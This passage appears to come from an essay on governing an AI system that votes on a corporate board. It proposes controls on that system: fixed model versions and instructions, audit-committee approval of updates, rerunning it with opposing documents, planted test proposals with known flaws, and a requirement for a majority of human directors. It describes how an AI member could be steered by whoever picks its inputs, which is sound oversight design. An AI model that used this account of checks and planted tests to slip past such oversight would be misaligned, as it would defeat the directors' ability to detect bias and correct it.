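The most direct protection is to control changes to the AI. The board could fix the model version and instructions before anyone knows the agenda, and keep a record of both that managers can't edit. Samruk-Kazyna's audit committee, which consists entirely of independent directors, could approve updates. These controls wouldn't remove a bias that was there from the start, and the government appoints the independent directors too, so an outside auditor should be able to inspect the record.

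To guard against a one-sided selection of documents, every director could have the right to add papers to the AI member's file. The board could also run the system again with a file assembled by an opponent of the proposal. If the vote changes, the directors learn that it depends on which papers the system sees, and they can argue about those papers. The board could occasionally insert a test proposal with a known flaw, such as a forecast that contradicts the accounts, to check whether the AI member ever votes no.

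The board could limit the remaining damage by requiring every proposal to win a majority of the human directors as well as of the whole board. Nobody could then get a proposal passed by steering the AI member, even on a board with six human directors, where its vote would otherwise break a tie. The AI member could still block a proposal with only narrow human support, so its owner would keep some power over the result.

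Board members should also vote without seeing each other's votes and record the AI member's vote and reasons, so that the minutes show each time the AI's vote changed the result.
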